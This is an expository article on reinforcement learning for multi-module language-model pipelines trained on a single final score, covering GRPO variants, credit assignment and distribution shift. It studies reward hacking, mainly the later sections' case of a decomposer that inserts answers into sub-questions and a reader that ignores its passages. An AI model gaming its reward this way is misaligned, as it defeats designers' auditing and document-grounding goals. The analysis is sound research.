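# Reward hacking and distribution shift in language-model pipelines trained on a single final score

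## Pipelines of language models and the single score that trains them

A language-model pipeline is a program that produces one output by passing data through several calls to language models and through ordinary tools such as a search engine. It is also called a "compound AI system" or a "language-model program". Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results in AI increasingly came from such systems. Each language-model call in a pipeline is a module with its own prompt and inputs. A module's role is its job, which the designer normally writes into the prompt. Upstream modules run earlier and produce what downstream modules receive.

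A developer can write prompts for the models in a pipeline and leave the models unchanged, or train them with reinforcement learning. To train them, the developer runs the pipeline many times, gives each finished run a single score, and adjusts the modules so that high-scoring runs become more common. This usually raises the score, but it also lets a module raise the score in ways the designer didn't intend, because the score normally depends only on the final output.

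### One question through four steps

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pipeline to answer questions using Wikipedia and reported every intermediate output for one question. The question was what the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996. Answering it requires knowing that Vermont plays in the America East Conference and that this conference used to be called the North Atlantic Conference.

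| Step | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Query writer (language model) | Its prompt and the question | Two searches: the name of the team's current conference, and "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996" |
| Retriever (search tool) | The two searches | Ten Wikipedia passages, five for each search |
| Selector (language model) | Its prompt, the question and the ten passages | The number of one passage, on the America East Conference |
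| Reader (language model) | Its prompt, the question and that passage | "North Atlantic Conference" |

One complete run like this is called a rollout. The reader received neither the searches nor the nine passages that the selector dropped. Many pipelines have no selector, so the reader gets whatever the retriever found. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performed all three language-model steps, with a different prompt for each. Training did not change the search tool.

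The run's final answer was correct, but its intermediate steps were flawed. The second search query mentioned neither Vermont nor America East, and it returned passages about five different conferences, one of which happened to be the right one. Two passages from the first search did place Vermont's teams in America East, but the selector discarded both, and the passage it kept does not mention Vermont. The reader therefore had to infer the link between Vermont and the conference. It may have matched the dates, or the model may have already learned the fact in its original training, and the answer would be the same in either case.

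Before reinforcement learning, when the modules had only learned to imitate examples, the same pipeline wrote one search, got ten passages about Vermont and its teams, kept eight of them and gave the wrong answer, "Yankee Conference". Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to better collaboration among the modules. One chosen question is weak evidence for that, and the averages are better evidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the pipeline's average F1 rose from 44.69 to 48.29 after reinforcement learning. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, here on a scale up to 100.

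### Why designers divide the work

A single model could do all of this in one long conversation, as many agents do, appending each step to a growing prompt. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for splitting the work into modules. The program fixes which inputs each module gets, so a developer can test query writing by itself, and a module called for the fifth time does not receive the text of the first four calls. Other modules don't see the reasoning a module writes before its output. For example, in the paper's fact-checking pipeline, one module reads search results and takes notes. The module that writes the next search receives the claim and the notes, but not the search results.

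Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, add reasons for dividing the work that apply after training. A reader that answers from the retrieved passages stays correct when somebody updates the documents. Their reader's prompt includes the instruction "Do not rely on outside knowledge that conflicts with the passages." A module that only breaks a hard question into smaller ones lets several cheaper models answer the parts in parallel, and leaves a record that an auditor can follow. Sometimes the division is the point of the system. In *PAPILLON*, by Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), a model on the user's own machine removes the private details from a request, sends the rewritten version to a stronger model over the internet, and uses the response to write a reply. If the first module copies the request unchanged, the system has failed to protect those details,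 even if the reply is excellent.

Another attraction of a pipeline is that its parts can be replaced, though this is harder in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with deployed systems and found that swapping in a newer model can break a workflow whose prompts and tests fit the old one. Some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one.

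In the same interviews, 16 of the 20 teams used workflows with steps laid out in advance, but only one used models trained by reinforcement learning. In an accompanying survey, 59% of 22 deployed systems combined several models. The data date from April to November 2025. Researchers have gone further with reinforcement learning, but they often train one module at a time. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) found that most work on research agents trains the module that plans the searches and keeps the weights of the rest fixed. By contrast, *CoSearch* (2026) trained a search agent together with the model that ranks its documents, and scored 2.7% higher in relative terms than a version with a fixed ranker. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) describes a ranker and an answer writer that learn from one shared reward on the final response.

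### The final score

The final score is the number that the whole run receives, and the scorer is whatever computes it: a few lines of code, a set of tests, or another model acting as judge. Ziems and colleagues write the goal of training as making this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(y,\rho)\sim\Phi_{\Pi,\Theta}(x)}\big[\,\mu(y,\rho,x,m)\,\big]$$

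Here $\Phi$ is the pipeline, $\Pi$ the set of its prompts and $\Theta$ the weights of its models. Each training example in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ has an input $x$, such as a question, and extra information $m$, such as the correct answer, which the scorer may use but the modules never receive. Running the pipeline on $x$ gives a final output $y$ and a record $\rho$ of every module call. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same $x$ can give a different $y$ and $\rho$ each time. The scorer is $\mu$. The first $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training examples, and the second is an average over runs. Reinforcement learning changes $\Theta$, while prompt optimisation, a rival method, searches for better $\Pi$ under the same score.

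The record $\rho$ appears inside the brackets, so the score could depend on the intermediate steps. Designers typically choose to score only whether $y$ is correct, mostly because final answers are easier to check than intermediate steps.

Ziems and colleagues trained programs on three tasks with quite different scores. The simplest score is exact match, used for Banking77, a collection of messages to a bank, each belonging to one of 77 categories. For "I have been waiting over a week. Is the card still coming?" the right label is "card arrival", and the program gets 1 for that label and 0 for any other. This program has only one module, and they included it as a sanity check.

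The fact-checking pipeline was scored by Recall@100, the share of the needed Wikipedia pages that appear among the (at most) 100 passages the program returns. For example, one claim about the director of *Miss Potter* and an award nomination needs three pages: the film, Chris Noonan, and the Academy Award for Best Director. Finding two of them scores about 0.67. Although the task is nominally to check claims, the score does not depend on a verdict or on the notes that the pipeline returns with the passages. A false note lowers the score only if it makes a later search worse.

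The privacy task needs a judging model, because no simple code can tell whether an e-mail is well written. Li and colleagues ask the judge whether the pipeline's reply is at least as good as a reference reply, and ask again with the two in the opposite order, since such judges tend to favour a position. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie. The judge also goes through a list of private items and checks which of them reached the outside model. When Li and colleagues optimised the prompts of this pipeline, they combined the marks as

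$$\frac{\text{quality} - \text{leakage} + \text{well-formedness}}{2}$$

where quality is 0 or 1, leakage is the fraction of private items passed on, and well-formedness is 1 if the rewritten request is a proper prompt. Suppose a user wants a thank-you note and the private items are "Sara", "IPAEP" and "FRC". A good reply from a well-formed request that still contains "FRC" gets (1 − 1/3 + 1)/2, or about 0.83. A good reply that leaks all three items gets 0.5, and so does a bad reply that leaks none. Anyone who cares about privacy would tell those two runs apart at once, but the total is identical.

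The quality mark is noisy as well. Li and colleagues found that human raters agreed with the judge on 34 of 50 pairs of replies. The raters agreed on 70.8% of the pairs where the judge had marked the first reply as worse and on 65.4% of those where it had marked the first reply as at least as good. Ziems and colleagues later used a composite of the same two qualities, again from a judging model, as the reward for reinforcement learning.

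### How reinforcement learning uses the score

In ordinary supervised training, a model learns to reproduce outputs that someone has supplied. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own outputs. The model answers the same question several times, and the scorer grades each attempt. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the words in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

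Ziems and colleagues build on a widely used version of this, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which expresses "better than average" as an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathcal{R})}{\text{std}(\mathcal{R})}$$

The reward of attempt $i$ is $r_i$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards in its group. If two of four attempts score 1 and the other two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result.

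Left to itself, this procedure can pull a model far from where it began. The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for a single model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

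The model in training is $\pi_\theta$ and the starting model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible outputs, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Ziems and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for one of their models and 0.04 for the other. The penalty doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so a query writer that learns to write sharper searches and one that stops searching can diverge equally from the starting model.

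The simplest way to apply this in a pipeline is to give every module that took part in a rollout the rollout's final score. This is outcome-only training if that score is the only reward. Chen and colleagues use a method close to this. All three of their modules receive the F1 score of the reader's answer, which is at most 1, minus a penalty for each module's own faults of form. The query writer loses 0.5 for writing more than four searches, the reader loses 0.5 for an overlong answer, and the selector loses 1 for repeating a passage number or breaking the required format. These penalties can cancel the whole reward for a correct answer, but they are usually zero.

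### Wrong scores and changed inputs

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend and would reject. Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective from the proxy used in training. Hacking occurs when training shifts a model toward outputs that do well on the proxy at the expense of the true objective. The Vermont question shows how easily a proxy can reward a wrong answer. "Yankee Conference" shares one word with the correct answer, "North Atlantic Conference", so half of its words are right and it covers a third of the correct answer. The usual formula gives it an F1 of 40 out of 100. That run did not involve hacking, but a reader that learned to end every guess about college sports with "Conference" would get the same partial credit.

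Better answer-checking removes this sort of error but leaves another. Wang and colleagues point out that checking a single model's final answers does not check how the model reached them. Cao and colleagues extend this point to pipelines, where a checker can be right about every answer without checking which module did the work. They call it role drift when a module departs from its role while the final score holds or rises, and they class it as a form of reward hacking. The user may still get a correct answer, so whether drift matters depends on why the designer split the task. Drift does no harm if the designer only wanted correct answers to questions like the training questions, but the designer may also have wanted answers that follow the documents, or steps that someone can audit, which the score does not measure.

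Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a module or pipeline receives and those it was trained on. It can occur even when the score has no fault. When Chen and colleagues trained their pipeline on HotpotQA and tested it on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it reached an F1 of 45.62, compared with 48.59 for the same pipeline trained on AmbigQA. Imitation alone had already reached 46.71 on AmbigQA, so the loss of about three points is larger than the gain from reinforcement learning there.

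Reward hacking and distribution shift can interact in one pipeline because a shortcut often works only while the inputs stay the same. Cao and colleagues use the question of whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, so a reader that ignores its passages and answers "yes" from memory gets the same full score as one that reads them. Replacing the passage with one that puts Mount Diablo in Nevada tests whether the reader follows its documents, and only the second reader changes its answer to "no". Training can also shift the inputs, even if the outside world stays the same. Each module's output is the next module's input, so when training changes how the query writer searches, the reader receives different passages and has to adapt to them while its own weights are changing too.

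## How one final score updates every module

A final score applies to a whole run, but reinforcement learning changes the probability of individual words, so a training algorithm has to turn one number into an update for every module call. Ziems and colleagues do this with multi-module GRPO, which extends Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) from single models to pipelines and gives every call in a run that run's score.

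### The algorithm

One training step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws four training questions and runs the pipeline 12 times on each.
2. The scorer gives each run one number. A run that breaks off, for example because the program can't parse a module's output, gets a substitute reward such as a formatting penalty.
3. For each question, the algorithm sorts the module calls into groups. A group holds calls to the same module at the same point in the order, such as every run's second call to the query writer.
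4. Each call takes the score of its run as its own reward.
5. The algorithm compares the rewards within each group and computes an advantage for each call.
6. It uses the advantages to update the weights.

The fact-checking pipeline searches four times. The first search uses the claim itself, and the program takes no notes after the last search, so a complete run calls the query writer and the note-taker three times each. Twelve complete runs give 72 calls in six groups.

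The advantage formula is the same as for a single model: the call's reward minus the mean of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the call produced then contributes

$$\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the call's advantage and $w$ is the new probability of the token divided by its old probability. The update increases the average of this quantity over the tokens of a call and then over the calls in the group, minus the usual penalty on distance from the starting model. Clipping removes the gain from pushing $w$ beyond a narrow band around 1, which keeps one lucky run from moving the model very far.

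Ordinary GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Multi-module GRPO compares calls to the same module across runs, even when their prompts differ. For example, by the second call, the query writer's notes differ from one run to another.

Runs can also differ in length, so some groups are missing calls. One setting drops incomplete groups. The experiments used the other, which fills each gap with a randomly chosen call to the same module from the same run. If a run fails after one query, that query also appears in the groups for second and third queries, so it can count three times with the failed run's low reward. A final selection step favours calls whose rewards differ, because a group with equal rewards has no effect on the weights.

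Ziems and colleagues also tried a variant that groups whole runs. It computes one advantage per run and applies it to every token from every module, dividing by the total length of the run. This avoids matching and padding, but it gives longer outputs more weight. A 400-token note counts 20 times as much as a 20-token query, whereas the main version weights the two calls equally. On the fact-checking task with Qwen3-8B, the whole-run variant scored 75.3 and the main version 71.0. But the variant also used a different loss function and extra tuning of group and batch sizes, so the comparison doesn't show which way of grouping is better.

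### Results on three tasks

Ziems and colleagues compared multi-module GRPO with MIPROv2, an automatic prompt optimiser, and with a combination of the two that optimises the prompts first and then trains the weights. The prompts in the untrained pipelines already included an instruction to reason before answering. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over three repetitions.

| Method | Banking77, Llama / Qwen | PAPILLON, Llama / Qwen | HoVer, Llama / Qwen | Average |
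|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.4 / 64.6 | 76.2 / 78.3 | 59.5 / 60.6 | 66.3 |
| Prompt optimisation | 59.4 / 65.9 | 83.9 / 78.1 | 63.4 / 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.7 / 64.9 | 83.9 / 83.3 | 60.2 / 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Both | 63.7 / 69.1 | 86.5 / 81.1 | 68.3 / 71.5 | 73.4 |

The fact-checking task used the HoVer dataset. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. All modules in a pipeline shared one set of trained weights, so an update from a query also changed the model that took the notes.

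The paper's headline gains of 7% for reinforcement learning and 11% for the combination are relative, equivalent to 4.9 and 7.1 points. Reinforcement learning alone beat prompt optimisation by only 1.2 points on average, and it took 18.7 hours on two H100 processors, while prompt optimisation took 1.4 hours on one. On HoVer with Llama, reinforcement learning added only 0.7 points by itself but 4.9 when it started from optimised prompts. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak starting model rarely produces a good run, so training has little to reinforce.

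These results show that copying one score to every call can improve a pipeline. Ziems and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the method handles hard credit-assignment problems without intermediate supervision. They describe a few HoVer examples in which the queries and notes changed, but they do not report any measure of whether each module kept to its role. PAPILLON's score mixes quality with privacy, so a five-point rise could come from better replies, better redaction or both.

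### When a useless search earns a reward

A small example shows how the copied score can go to the wrong call. Suppose a pipeline with a query writer, a search tool and a reader gets the earlier question of whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state (they are). Four runs go like this:

| Run | Search query | What the reader does | Score | Advantage of both calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
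| 1 | "Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo location" | Reads that both are in California, answers "yes" | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | "tallest mountains in the world" | Finds nothing relevant, guesses "yes" | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | "which state is Mount Diablo in, and Mount Tamalpais" | Misreads a passage, answers "no" | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | "same state meaning" | Finds nothing relevant, guesses "no" | 0 | −1 |

With two successes in four runs, the advantages are +1 and −1, as before. The useless query in run 2 becomes more likely because the reader guessed right, and the good query in run 3 becomes less likely because the reader made a mistake.

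With enough runs, errors of this kind tend to cancel. Suppose that good queries lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and useless ones 50% of the time, and that the query writer produces both equally often. The mean score is then 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.46. Good queries get an average advantage of +0.44 and useless ones −0.44. Half of the useless queries still earn a reward, but the average update favors good queries. Ziems and colleagues used 36,000 runs in training, which gives such errors many chances to cancel.

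A pipeline needs more averaging when more of the score's variation comes from outside the module being updated. One source of this variation is comparing outputs written from different prompts. For example, a reader given irrelevant passages will usually score badly whatever it writes, but the algorithm still compares it with readers given better passages.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, argue that outputs can be compared fairly only if they come from identical prompts. In one of their pipelines, a coding module and a testing module revise their work in turns. By the second turn, each prompt contains the code and tests from the first, so no two independent runs share a prompt. The algorithm therefore branches within a run. At every call, it samples four candidate outputs from the same prompt, scores them and continues from the best one. Each candidate needs an immediate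 reward, so they add local rewards for each module to the team's reward, and training no longer depends on the final outcome alone. Their largest gains are on planning tasks, where a single trained agent scores between 14% and 47% and their method scores between 96% and 99.5%. That comparison can't separate the effect of grouping outputs by prompt from the effect of having several modules.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*. Their pipeline rewrites a question into searches, selects documents and answers. One version of their training compared only calls with identical prompts and reached an F1 of 45.6 on HotpotQA. Another sampled four different rewrites of each question, let each run continue separately and compared the downstream calls despite their different inputs, reaching 49.4. They accept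 that mixed prompts add noise, but argue that comparing calls with identical prompts only teaches a module to respond well to the input it was given, while comparing calls with mixed prompts favours runs that succeed as a whole. The result comes from one pipeline with an 8-billion-parameter model, but it is evidence against the view that mixed prompts spoil the comparison.

### Long runs

The noise also grows with the number of calls. Zhang (2026) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that when every decision in a run gets the same credit, the effect of any one decision becomes harder to separate from the rest as the run gets longer. The argument is qualitative, and Zhang gives no proof or rate at which the noise grows.

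A simplified model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that the score is a sum of $n$ independent contributions, one from each call, all with the same variance. The correlation between one call's contribution and the score is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the number of runs needed to detect that contribution grows roughly in proportion to $n$. With the six calls of the HoVer pipeline the correlation is about 0.41. With 1,500 calls it is about 0.026, and detecting one call's effect takes about 250 times as many runs. Real calls aren't independent, and a single bad one can ruin a run, so these numbers are only illustrative.

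According to Zhang, most academic experiments use runs of 10 to 100 steps. Moonshot reports runs of up to 1,500 steps for its Kimi K2.5, which used reinforcement learning to train the model that assigns work to the others. Besides the final score, the reward included terms for working in parallel and for finishing subtasks. Counterfactual credit, which estimates what would have happened if one call had been different, is another way to recover a usable signal.

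### Modules that take part in different runs

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dr. MAS* that training can become unstable when some modules run only some of the time. In their search pipeline, one module decides whether the system needs more evidence, and calls a search module if it does or an answer-writing module if it doesn't. Standard GRPO computes one mean and one standard deviation over all runs of a question and uses them for every module, including those that took part in only a few of the runs.

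In an example with five runs, three answer without searching and score 1, and two search once, scoring 1 and 0. Over all five, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the two search calls get advantages of +0.5 and −2. If the algorithm compared the search calls only with each other, they would get +1 and −1. The shared baseline makes the search module's average advantage negative, whatever queries it wrote. This offset cancels out over many samples, because a model can't make all its possible outputs less likely at once, but with few samples it makes the updates larger and more erratic.

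Feng and colleagues put this into a formula. Apart from a correction term that they expect to be small, the shared baseline multiplies the average squared size of module $k$'s update by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all runs, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same quantities over the calls to module $k$. In the example the factor is (0.25 + 0.09)/0.16, or about 2.1. Their remedy, which gives the paper its name, is to use $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for module $k$, which makes the factor 1.

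The damage was greatest in a search pipeline with a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each module. Under standard GRPO, the system stopped calling its search module and averaged 28.0 accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 43.8 when each module had its own baseline. When Feng and colleagues gave each module only its own mean, accuracy rose to 39.1, and with only its own standard deviation it rose to 42.9. Only the normalisation differed between these versions, so this is good evidence that the shared baseline caused the collapse.

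The problem was usually much milder. The paper's headline 15.2% gain on search is a relative gain averaged over four settings. In absolute terms, the gains were 1.8, 2.4, 1.1 and 15.8 points, so about three quarters of the total comes from the one collapse. On mathematics problems, the average relative gain was 5.6%, or about three points.

The formula also shows that a pipeline is at risk when it combines whole-run grouping with a program that can skip modules. If every run calls each module the same number of times, then $\mu_k = \mu$ and $\sigma_k = \sigma$ for every module, and the factor is already 1. The main version of multi-module GRPO is also safe because it computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each module and each position. Feng and colleagues say that their method does not solve the problem of credit across modules and turns. The search module gets a fair scale,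 but a good search still loses credit when the answer module makes a mistake.

### Shortcuts that really raise the score

The 7-billion-parameter system scored worse when it stopped searching. This was an optimisation failure, and a better algorithm fixed it. A shortcut that raises the score is not an optimisation failure, so a better algorithm may not remove it.

Suppose the reader in the mountain example can answer either from its passages or from memory. The search tool sometimes returns the wrong page, so reading gives the correct answer 90% of the time, while memory gives it 95% of the time on the training questions. If the reader does each equally often, answering from memory gets an average advantage of about +0.1 and reading about −0.1. Individual runs will be misleading, as before, but over many runs the reader moves towards answering from memory. Cao and colleagues explain the reader's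 drift in one of their pipelines this way, because the retriever was imperfect and memory was often the safer choice.

More data, longer training, larger groups and separate baselines wouldn't help here, because they reduce noise in the advantage estimate, and this estimate is already correct. Perfect credit assignment wouldn't help either, since the reader's change of method did cause the higher score.

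The distinction gives a rough way to interpret a module's odd behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues normally penalize each module for output in the wrong form. When they trained on the final F1 alone, the query rewriter went from about two searches per question to more than six, and the share of invalid document selections rose from 0.05% to 3.8%. F1 on the test questions fell from 49.5 to 44.0, so this doesn't look like a shortcut to a higher score. The extra searches probably spread because the final score only weakly discouraged them.

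### One score for different divisions of labour

A module can also depart from its role without raising the score. For the earlier question about the former name of the Vermont soccer team's conference, the query writer in one pipeline searches for the team's conference and its history, and the reader combines the passages into "North Atlantic Conference". In another pipeline, the query writer produces the answer from memory and searches for "North Atlantic Conference 1988 to 1996", and the reader copies the name from the title of the first result. Both runs score 1. If the two pipelines are right equally often on the training questions, they have the same expected reward, even though in the second the query writer, rather than the reader, works out the answer.

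The general argument takes one line. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the message that an upstream module passes on and $y$ the final answer. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor on the right describes the upstream module, and the second describes the downstream module. A score based only on the answer depends only on the left side, which many different pairs of modules can produce. Cao and colleagues relate this to underspecification, a known problem in machine learning in which models with different internal mechanisms do equally well on the test data. In a pipeline, solutions that score equally well can also divide the work between modules differently.

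The objective also includes a penalty on distance from the starting model, which breaks some of the ties between divisions of labour that earn the same score. Before training, the modules follow their prompts at least roughly, so the penalty favours divisions of labour close to the intended one. But Ziems and colleagues used small penalty weights, so even a slight gain in the score could outweigh this preference.

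Otherwise the outcome depends on factors the designer may not have considered, such as how the algorithm weights the modules. If two modules could both learn to fix the same kind of error, the one with the larger updates will tend to learn it first, leaving less for the other to learn. The main version of multi-module GRPO favours modules that run more often, because a module that runs three times per question contributes three groups of calls and a module that runs once contributes one. Whole-run grouping instead favours modules that write at length. These weightings follow from the formulas, but Ziems and colleagues did not test whether they move work from one module to another.

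How easily a module discovers a behaviour also matters, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the module has tried. If a module does something once in 1,000 calls, the behaviour appears in only about 1% of groups of 12, so training may not reinforce it for a long time. Once it appears, training can reinforce it strongly. If the run containing it gives the only correct answer of the 12, that run gets an advantage of +3.3 and each of the others gets −0.3. Cao and colleagues' reader drifted gradually, but an upstream module in their other pipeline changed little for several passes through the training data and then changed abruptly. They think training discovered the shortcut at that point.

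The modules also differ in how much training them can raise the score. In the pipeline of Chen, Yang and colleagues, F1 was 21.5 before training and 49.5 after training all three modules. Training the query rewriter alone brought it to 46.2, but training the answering module alone brought it only to 29.0. The gap can be wider when the modules run on models of different sizes, as when a designer uses a strong model to plan and cheap ones to carry out the steps. Cao and colleagues deliberately built such a pipeline, with a 7-billion-parameter model that breaks questions into parts and a 0.5-billion-parameter model that answers them. The small model often can't answer the parts, so the quickest way for the large model to raise the score is to do that work itself.

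## Upstream modules that put the answer into their instructions

An upstream module can take over a downstream module's work without any change to the program. It still writes sub-questions or hints, but includes in them what the next module was supposed to find. Cao and colleagues measured this in their pipeline, which had a strong planning model and a weak solving model, and concluded that most of the accuracy gained in training came from the planner doing the solver's job. Their measurements are good evidence that this happens, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the gain.

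### The decomposer and the solver

The pipeline answers questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires several facts from a set of passages. The 7-billion-parameter model, the decomposer, reads the question and the passages and writes two to four sub-questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter model, the solver, answers them in order and returns the final answer. Later sub-questions refer to earlier answers by number, so "#1" stands for the solver's first answer. The decomposer's prompt illustrates this rule with a question about the country that contains Mount Everest. The decomposer should write "What is the population of #1?" instead of "What is the population of Nepal?"

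One of the published examples asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer wrote this:

| Sub-question | What the prompt called for |
|---|---|
| 1. "Where is Imperial, Texas located?" | A question like this one |
| 2. "Which counties are located near Pecos County, Texas?" | "#1" in place of the county's name |
| 3. "Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with?" | "#1" in place of the county's name |

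The intended chain goes from Imperial to Pecos County to Crockett County. The decomposer took the first link from the passages and wrote it into the second and third sub-questions. The solver's answer to the first sub-question therefore has no effect. If the solver answered "Ohio", the third sub-question would be the same.

Cao and colleagues counted how many sub-questions contained an answer entity, a name the solver was supposed to find. They trained the pipeline for ten epochs (passes through the training questions) with three random seeds and tested it on 200 questions. They then repeated the training with a role penalty, which discourages changes in how strongly the role prompt affects the decomposer's output.

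| | Before training | Final score only | With role penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.240 | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Sub-questions with an answer entity | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy without passages | not reported | 0.050 | 0.080 |

The starting accuracy is calculated from the gains that Cao and colleagues report. The last row comes from a test in which they removed all the passages. Accuracy collapsed in both trained systems, so the decomposer was getting the names from the passages rather than from memory.

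Insertion increased in every seed, by a factor of two to five. The rate changed little for four epochs, then tripled within one epoch.

A rate of 0.60 may be close to the maximum. In a list of three sub-questions like the one above, the first has no earlier answer to reveal, so at most two of the three would normally contain an inserted name. Most lists could therefore contain an inserted name even though 40% of the sub-questions do not. Cao and colleagues do not report the rate per list.

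### Why insertion spreads slowly and then quickly

A toy model with invented numbers shows how training on the final score could produce such a curve. Suppose the decomposer makes one choice for each question. With probability $p$ it inserts an answer, and otherwise it writes a clean list. The solver then succeeds with probability $a = 0.7$ after an insertion and $b = 0.2$ after a clean list. A single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of inserting:

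$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

Cao and colleagues trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that compares each reward with a baseline. If the decomposer inserts, the update changes $\theta$ by $\eta\,(r - \bar r)(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r$ the reward and $\bar r$ the baseline. If it writes a clean list, the change is $-\eta\,(r - \bar r)\,p$. Averaging over both choices cancels the baseline and leaves

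$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\, p(1-p)(a-b)$$

A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,(a-b)\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice, and it is small when insertion is rare. There are then few insertions to reward, and the same change in $\theta$ has less effect on $p$. Cao and colleagues ran each question four times and compared the results, so the decomposer learns about insertion from a group of four only if it inserted the answer in some runs and not in others.

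| Probability of inserting | Groups of four with both choices | Increase in $p$ per update, with $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 0.0002 |
| 0.14 | 45% | 0.007 |
| 0.50 | 88% | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | 59% | 0.013 |

Growth is about 160 times as fast at 50% as at 2%. It slows again near 100%, where too few clean lists remain for comparison.

How much the rise speeds up depends heavily on the starting rate. If $p$ starts at 0.02, the climb to 0.05 takes 55% of the time needed to reach 0.60, and the climb from 0.20 to 0.60 takes only 14%. If $p$ starts at 0.14, the measured rate, the climb from 0.20 to 0.60 takes 73% of the time. A single choice that began at 14% would therefore speed up only mildly, which doesn't fit a rate that tripled in one epoch.

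One possible explanation is that the 14% consisted mostly of incidental insertions that did little for the score, while a more useful habit, such as always naming the entity in the last sub-question, was much rarer at first. The advantage of inserting may also have grown during training. The published measurements can't separate these explanations, but they are consistent with a weak signal that becomes strong. Cao and colleagues compared the weight changes from one epoch to the next and found that their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, near 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.23 to 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5 and then fell.

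The speed also depends on $a-b$, the advantage of inserting, which is large here because even a weak solver can copy a name. Insertion should spread more slowly or not at all with a solver that answers clean lists nearly as well, but Cao and colleagues did not test one.

### How much of the gain came from insertion

Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared when the penalty kept the decomposer in its role. They treat this as a measure of how much of the gain depended on role drift.

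The pipeline got about 48 of the 200 questions right before training, 110 after ordinary training and 59 after training with the penalty. Training therefore added about 62 correct answers without the penalty and 11 with it, which makes the mean gain 82% smaller. The 86% figure is the average of the percentages for the three seeds, with a spread of 19 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to more than 100%. The loss is clearly large, but three seeds are too few to estimate it precisely.

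The larger difficulty is that the penalty may have blocked legitimate learning as well as insertion. Cao and colleagues also trained the pipeline with weaker penalties. Insertion fell almost steadily as the penalty increased, while accuracy dropped at strengths between 0.10 and 0.50 and partly recovered, to 0.35, at 1.00. If insertion alone explained the accuracy, the lowest accuracy should have come with the lowest insertion rate. Cao and colleagues suggest that only a strong enough penalty forces the decomposer to find a legitimate strategy. If they are right, the accuracy lost at any one strength isn't simply the part that came from insertion.

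The main result, 0.297, also used a strength of 1.00. The two figures for this setting, 0.297 and 0.35, differ by about 11 answers out of 200, as many as the entire gain that remained under the penalty. With 0.35 in place of 0.297, the share of the gain lost to the penalty would be about 65%.

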